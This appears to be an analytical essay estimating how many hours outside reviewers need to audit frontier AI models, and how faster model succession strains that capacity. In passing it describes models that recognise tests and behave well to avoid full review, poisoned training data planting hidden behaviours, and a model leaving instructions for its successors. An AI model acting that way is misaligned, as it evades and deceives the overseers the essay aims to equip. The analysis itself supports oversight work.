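Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to measure this more directly in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They showed a judge model one real transcript and one from an audit, and asked which was the audit. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit would pass as real half the time. Standard Petri audits passed in 4.6% of comparisons. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the rate to 32.8%.

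It worked much less well in a high-stakes scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. With a rewritten scenario and the real materials, those audits passed only 19.3% of the time. Souly and colleagues had a similar problem, since models could barely distinguish the researchers' simulated everyday coding from real use but could still identify the sabotage tests. The situations that matter most to a safety review are unusual in real life, which gives a model good grounds to treat them as possible tests.

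Making tests realistic takes hours of skilled work, and it works best with material that only the developer can supply. If reviewers can't make the tests realistic enough, they may be unable to reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

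### Reviewing only what changed

Reviewers can also save hours by looking closely at a new version only where its test results differ from its predecessor's. The central estimate already includes much of this saving, since it allows 3,000 hours for an upgrade and 8,500 for a new model.

Reviewers should compare each new model with the last one that had a full review. If they instead compared it with the model just before it and ignored any increase of less than two points on a danger test, ten updates in a row could raise the score by almost 20 points without triggering a closer look.

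The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their hidden behaviours with just 6,000 training conversations, half of which were ordinary chat. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised its score on a Petri audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A similarly small dataset could presumably make a model behave much worse.

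A repair can invalidate earlier findings. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can worsen another, so they rejected methods that significantly worsened any of the ten failures.

New tools can do the same without any training. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gave three frontier models the same added instructions for helping users verify answers. One model's score rose to the maximum and another's did not change. So a reviewer who tested a set of tools with last year's model cannot assume the tools will work the same way with this year's.

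### Checking a random sample

If developers release too many variants to check, reviewers can pick some at random. Suppose that 5% of variants have a serious fault and reviewers check 20. Each one has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that they find no faulty variant is:

> 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

To bring the risk below 5%, they would have to check 59. At 300 hours each, that is 17,700 hours instead of 6,000.

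This calculation assumes a very large number of variants. The central count has only 56 a year, and if three of those are faulty, a sample of 20 misses all three about 26% of the time. Reviewers would need to check 35 of the 56 to bring the chance of missing all three below 5%.

It also assumes that a check always finds the fault. If it succeeds only 58% of the time, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, the chance of finding nothing in 20 checks from a large group rises from 36% to 56%:

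> (1 − 0.05 × 0.58)^20 ≈ 0.56

Checking half of the 32 smaller versions and changes of safeguards or tools would save only 4,800 hours, or 2% of the annual estimate, because all 32 together need 9,600. Sampling half of the 24 upgrades would save 36,000 hours, but upgrades are more capable than their predecessors, so each one skipped could have a new and dangerous ability.

Random checks make more sense for customers' fine-tunes or for many similar internal uses of one model. They also give developers a reason to be careful with every variant, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones reviewers will choose. If reviewers find a fault in one variant, they should check the others made in the same way.

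### Full reviews only above a threshold

Another option is to give every new model a short screening and reserve the full review for those that exceed a risk threshold, such as a certain score on hacking tests. If each screening takes 300 hours and five of the 15 new models exceed the threshold, the total is:

> 15 × 300 + 5 × 8,500 = 47,000 hours

Full reviews of all 15 models would take 127,500 hours. The saving depends on how many models exceed the threshold, and new frontier models are the most likely to do so. If 12 of the 15 did, the total would be 106,500 hours, a saving of only 16%.

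The screening can also miss a dangerous model. If five models a year should exceed the threshold and the screening misses one in five, one dangerous model a year goes without a full review. Lowering the threshold reduces this risk, but each extra model above it takes another 8,500 hours to review.

The table applies these savings to the central estimate. The automation rows use the formula above. In the cautious version, new models and upgrades take 69.5% of their original hours, and the other classes are unchanged.

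| Change | Hours needed per year | Ratio at 40% of time | Ratio at 20% of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 223,500 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Check half of the 32 smaller variants | 218,700 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Check half of the 24 upgrades | 187,500 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Cautious automation | 162,700 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Full reviews for 5 of the 15 new models | 143,000 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| Cautious automation and the threshold together | 108,100 | 1.81 | 0.91 |
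| 80% of all work ten times faster | 62,600 | 3.13 | 1.56 |

Cautious automation and a threshold for full review would together halve the reviewer-hours needed, but there would still be a small shortage if reviewers spent only 20% of their time on reviews. The two savings also share a weakness, because a short screening would depend heavily on automated tests. A model that recognised those tests and behaved well during them could stay below the threshold and so avoid the full review, where people might have noticed what it was doing.

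## What faster model succession does to the estimate

Automation and narrower reviews reduce the hours each model needs. Faster *model succession*, the replacement of one model generation by the next, can cancel those savings because reviewers have more generations to examine. It can also make each review longer if the older model helped build the newer one.

### Progress, releases and internal generations

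Capability progress is how much the best models improve in a year. Release cadence is how many new models or variants a developer puts into use in that time. Developers also keep some generations internal between public releases. Any of these can speed up without the others, and each affects reviewers differently.

> releases per year = progress per year ÷ progress per release

Suppose a developer's models gain 20 points a year on some capability index, and it releases four five-point upgrades a year. At the 3,000 hours per upgrade used in the central estimate, these take 12,000 hours to review. If progress doubles to 40 points a year, the developer can release eight five-point upgrades, which take 24,000 hours, or four ten-point upgrades. The second option keeps the number of reviews at four, but a ten-point step may be so large that little of the previous review still applies. If each upgrade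 then needs a full review of 8,500 hours, the four take 34,000 hours, more than the eight smaller upgrades.

A developer can train several successive models without releasing any of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. That is about one every six weeks, or nine a year.

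The central count allowed for only two internal deployments per developer per year. If all eight developers made nine a year, there would be 72 instead of 16. At 900 hours each, the 56 extra deployments would raise the total need from 223,500 to 273,900 hours and lower the coverage ratio from 0.88 to 0.72, even with no change in public releases. Assuming that all eight companies match Anthropic's pace probably overstates the number of deployments, but 900 hours is too few for a model that outsiders never test in any other way.

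### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, METR saw Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

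METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that about 80% of it comes from using AI in research. Taken literally, this means that a rate that doubled would have reached only about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help. But people still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions.

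Anthropic's redactions to the report of about 100 pages removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster.

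The public record is more ambiguous. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic published a speed-up of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included the newer internal models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even released models are becoming harder to assess.

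Other measures suggest very different speeds because they count different things. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

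Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still implies that the average Anthropic researcher gets more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree. A simple formula (an illustration, not Kwa's own model) shows why the answer is sensitive to assumptions. Suppose that research output is proportional to the amount of code, raised to the power of coding's share of the work, and that all other work stays the same:

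> coding is one-third of the work: 8^(1/3) = 2.0 times the output
>
> coding is one-fifth of the work: 8^(1/5) ≈ 1.5 times the output

Both results also assume that the new code is as good as the old. If it is wordier or less useful, the gain is smaller.

OpenAI has published a goal but not a comparable rate. According to the Indian Express, the company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* independently estimated that research engineering had sped up by a factor of about 1.6 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, so total progress would have sped up by less.

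The acceleration has several other possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals, or trained an unusually large model that brought later gains forward. He doubted that AI-driven research was the cause. METR's later finding counts against the explanation based on computing power, at least as an account of the whole year. It does not count against the idea that Anthropic started from a low base, and METR says the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

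Benchmark scores may also overstate useful progress because they measure tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR's *Notes* summarise an earlier study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

The evidence therefore supports a doubling at one company on measurable tasks, probably caused mainly by AI. It does not show that the whole industry has sped up as much, and it gives little indication of how many models companies will release.

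### Coverage at two, five and ten times the cadence

The first calculation multiplies every class in the annual count by the same number and leaves the hours per review unchanged. The two automation columns use the earlier assumptions that tools make either 80% of the testing for new models and upgrades, or 80% of all review work, ten times as fast.

| Cadence | Hours needed per year | Ratio, no automation | Ratio, cautious automation | Ratio, 80% of all work automated |
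| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 223,500 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 3.13 |
| 2 times | 447,000 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| 5 times | 1,117,500 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 10 times | 2,235,000 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

These ratios assume that reviewers spend 40% of their time on reviews. If they spend 20%, the ratios halve. Doubling the rate of model releases more than cancels the time saved under the cautious automation scenario, and at five times the present rate there are too few reviewers even under the optimistic one.

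Reviewers would probably respond to faster releases by doing less for each model. If they spent all their 195,840 hours on the current 39 new models and upgrades, each release would get about 5,000 hours, the bottom of the range for a full review. If releases came twice as often, each would get about 2,500 hours. At ten times the current rate, each would get about 500 hours, enough for only one narrow review.

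The table may overstate the reviewer-hours needed if more frequent releases just divide the same progress into smaller steps, because a smaller step should take less time to review. But each review still includes some fixed work, such as setting up access and running a short check in every risk area. If that takes 300 hours per review, the fixed work alone for 390 new models and upgrades a year would take 117,000 hours, or 60% of the available time.

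A tenfold speedup is an extreme case, but plausible changes from one generation to the next could add up to it. Suppose a developer starts with a new internal generation every seven weeks, and each interval is 10% shorter than the one before. The interval falls to less than half its original length after seven generations, or about 36 weeks, and to a tenth after 22 generations, or 63 weeks.

Nobody has observed a steady pattern like this. Training runs, experiments and computing power could all stop the intervals from shrinking. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

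The supply of reviewers can also grow. The next table shows the ratios if the cadence reaches the stated level after two years, staff grows at a steady rate until then, and automation is cautious. Without automation, each ratio is 27% lower.

| Staff growth per year | Technical staff after two years | Ratio at 2 times the cadence | At 5 times | At 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 272 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
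| 25% | 425 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 612 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1,088 | 2.41 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The field could keep up with a doubled rate of model releases by growing 50% a year, but a fivefold increase would require it to more than double every year.

The last row also overstates the supply of reviewers. If the field doubles every year, half of its staff are always in their first year. In the earlier estimate, a newcomer counts as 0.3 of an experienced reviewer, so the 1,088 people would supply as many hours as about 707 experienced reviewers. The ratio at five times the cadence would then be 0.63 instead of 0.96.

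### Reviews that finish too late

A developer can be short of time even when reviewers have hours to spare. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will last four months, or about 17 weeks. If a new model takes the industry's lead every seven weeks, an assumption close to the interval between Anthropic's recent internal models, the lead changes about two and a half times during the pilot:

> 17.3 weeks ÷ 7 weeks ≈ 2.5

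The table shows the average number of new leading models that appear before the review is finished, for other review lengths and cadences.

| Length of review | A new leader every 7 weeks | Every 3.5 weeks | Every 1.4 weeks | Every 0.7 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 weeks | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 24.8 |

Reviews are already falling behind model development. Anthropic's August risk report described its models as of 15 July 2026. thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems quite long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July cut-off. By then Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4.

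METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time. Outsiders can make less use of an early warning if they hear about it two model generations later.

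METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, dated May, likewise covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not the stronger Mythos Preview.

Some findings stay relevant for longer. If Apollo discovers that OpenAI's monitors do not cover part of the company's internal use, the gap may remain through several model generations. Reviewers can also tell a developer about a serious fault on the day they find it, long before they publish. The delay mostly affects conclusions about what a particular model can do and how it behaves.

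Developers can try to keep a conclusion valid for longer by stating in advance which later models it covers. Anthropic did this in its first sabotage risk report in 2025, as METR noted in its review. The approach suits small steps between models. But if the stated scope allows for six months of progress at the old rate, a developer that progresses twice as fast will exceed that scope after three months.

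### Why delays start before reviewers are fully busy

Reviews can be badly delayed even when the coverage ratio is slightly above 1. If a model arrived exactly every five weeks and each review took exactly four, no model would wait. But releases are irregular, some reviews take much longer than planned, and a team cannot carry unused hours from an idle week over to a busy month.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one team. It assumes that models arrive at random times and that review lengths vary widely (technically, that they follow an exponential distribution). If *u* is the share of its review time that the team is busy:

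> average wait = average length of a review × u ÷ (1 − u)

When the coverage ratio is above 1, *u* is 1 divided by that ratio. The table uses an average review time of four weeks. The last column is for ten teams that share one queue, so the next model goes to whichever team is free.

| Share of time busy | Coverage ratio | Average wait, one team | Average wait, ten teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
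| 50% | 2.00 | 4 weeks | Less than a day |
| 80% | 1.25 | 16 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| 90% | 1.11 | 36 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 95% | 1.05 | 76 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

Adding only one-eighth more models raises a single team's workload from 80% to 90% of capacity, but it more than doubles the average wait. The wait grows this much because the formula divides by 1 − *u*, the share of the team's time available to clear a backlog, which falls from 20% to 10%. At 100% of capacity, the team has no spare time and the queue grows indefinitely.

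Shared queues help a lot, but reviewers can share work only if they have the right skills, the developer's permission and no conflict of interest. The real situation therefore lies between the last two columns, and for scarce specialties it is probably closer to the single team.

The waits also depend on two of the formula's assumptions. The single team's waits would be half as long if all reviews took the same time, and waits would be longer if several developers released models in the same week to compete with each other. Developers do not usually hold a model back until a reviewer is free, so in practice queues mostly lead to shorter, later or missing reviews. Reviewer capacity at least 25% above the yearly need seems sensible, even with shared queues.

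### When one model helps to build the next

Faster succession increases the number of reviews, and it can also add hours to each one. When people build a model, reviewers ask what it can do and how it behaves. If an earlier model wrote much of the training data, the code or the tests, reviewers also have to ask whether that model introduced faults, deliberately or not, and whether the new model inherited them.

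In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, leaves less time in each round to check a model before it starts work on the next one. A stronger model does more of the work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner. If a new generation arrives every seven weeks and a review takes four months, the model under review could have helped build two successors before reviewers finish.

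Training data is the first thing to examine. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 2,400 examples were enough to change a model's behaviour. Suppose an older model hid that many harmful ones in a set of one million. The number a reviewer would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

> ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0024) ≈ 1,250 examples

At a minute each, that takes 21 hours. If only 100 of the million were harmful, the reviewer would have to read 30,000 examples, which takes about 500 hours. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a harmful example on sight. This assumption is weak because an example can look harmless alone and still shift a model's behaviour in combination with others.

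Next, reviewers need to know which training code the older model wrote, who approved it, and whether the model graded its successor's answers during training. A grader that rewards the wrong thing may do more damage than a few bad examples. Reviewers would also want to look for messages between generations, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions. Reviewers of a later version would have to find out where any such instructions ended up and whether the newer model acted on them.

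An older model may have written the tests its successor passed, so reviewers need to check the tests too. The older model could repeat its own blind spots in them without intending to deceive. Its tests may also be easy to recognise as tests. METR's notes describe a November study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. Reviewers can write some new tests without AI help, or use another company's model, but both take time.

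There is no published estimate of the extra hours. One way to get a rough figure is to treat data, training and tests as three narrow reviews of 100 to 500 hours each, or 900 hours in total at the central value. That adds 11% to a full review of 8,500 hours and 30% to an upgrade review. For all 39 new models and upgrades:

> 39 × 900 = 35,100 extra hours a year

The need rises to 258,600 reviewer-hours, and the coverage ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.76. This estimate of the hours needed is probably too high for models that people still mainly built, and too low if AI systems ran most of the project.

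AI-built models could also be easier to review in one respect. Agents usually leave a full transcript of what they did, whereas an engineer may not remember why he changed a setting months earlier. But the developer has to let outsiders see the transcripts, and somebody has to read them or check the AI tools that do.

Anthropic's safety policy treats this kind of acceleration as a warning sign. It has a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans that by the time it meets the threshold,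 it will have made its models harder to steal and will be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. Outside reviewers would then have to verify those measures too.

### How many models reviewers could cover

The formula can also run in the other direction. Instead of asking how many hours a given number of models needs, it can give the number of models that the available hours allow:

> reviewed models per year = available hours ÷ hours per review

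| What each review includes | Hours each | Models per year at 40% of time | Models per year at 20% of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review, lower end | 5,000 | 39 | 20 |
| Full review with cautious automation | 5,900 | 33 | 17 |
| Full review, central value | 8,500 | 23 | 12 |
| Full review plus a check of the predecessor's work | 9,400 | 21 | 10 |
| New model with its share of upgrades, variants and internal deployments | 14,900 | 13 | 7 |
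| Ambitious full review | 33,000 | 6 | 3 |

In every row except the fifth, reviewers spend all their time on full reviews. The fifth row uses 14,900 hours per new model, which is the central estimate of all the hours needed in a year divided by the 15 new models expected in that year. At that rate, present reviewers could cover 7 to 13 new models and all the review work that follows from them, or about one or two new models for each of eight developers.

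### Whether to slow down to the speed of review

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for slowing down in September 2026. KSL reports that he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The argument for a quota based on reviewers' hours is similar, though he did not propose one. If reviewers finish after the next model is in use, their evidence cannot affect the decision it was meant to inform. And once models help build their successors, a fault nobody has had time to find may spread to them. McCandlish adds that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, so he wants outsiders to be able to measure it.

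OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, according to the Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. On that view, a shortage of outside reviewers is no reason to hold a model back, because the developer is responsible for testing it.

There are also practical arguments against a quota. Faster progress brings benefits sooner, and sometimes a new model is safer than the one it replaces, so a delay can keep people on the less safe one. A developer that waits alone may also fall behind its competitors. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap suggests that Anthropic takes competition seriously, and METR found that Anthropic was still accelerating when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A quota would also give a few small organisations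 great influence over the industry, even though the hours they have for review depend partly on their own choices.

The estimate ranges from 3 to 39 models a year, depending on what a review includes and how much time reviewers give to it, so regulators could not use it to defend a precise limit. They could instead require a particular review before a particular step and let the availability of reviewers determine how quickly models proceed. Developers would then have a reason to pay for training more reviewers, but would not choose who reviews their models.

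The step they choose matters more than the quota. A limit on public releases would not slow capability progress if developers responded with fewer, larger steps, and it could encourage them to keep more generations inside the company, where outsiders see least. Anthropic trained three models in about four months without releasing any of them. Requiring a model to pass review before it does substantial work on its successor would address that problem directly. It would also burden developers far more, since with a new generation every seven weeks, a four-month review would delay the next one by more than two cycles.
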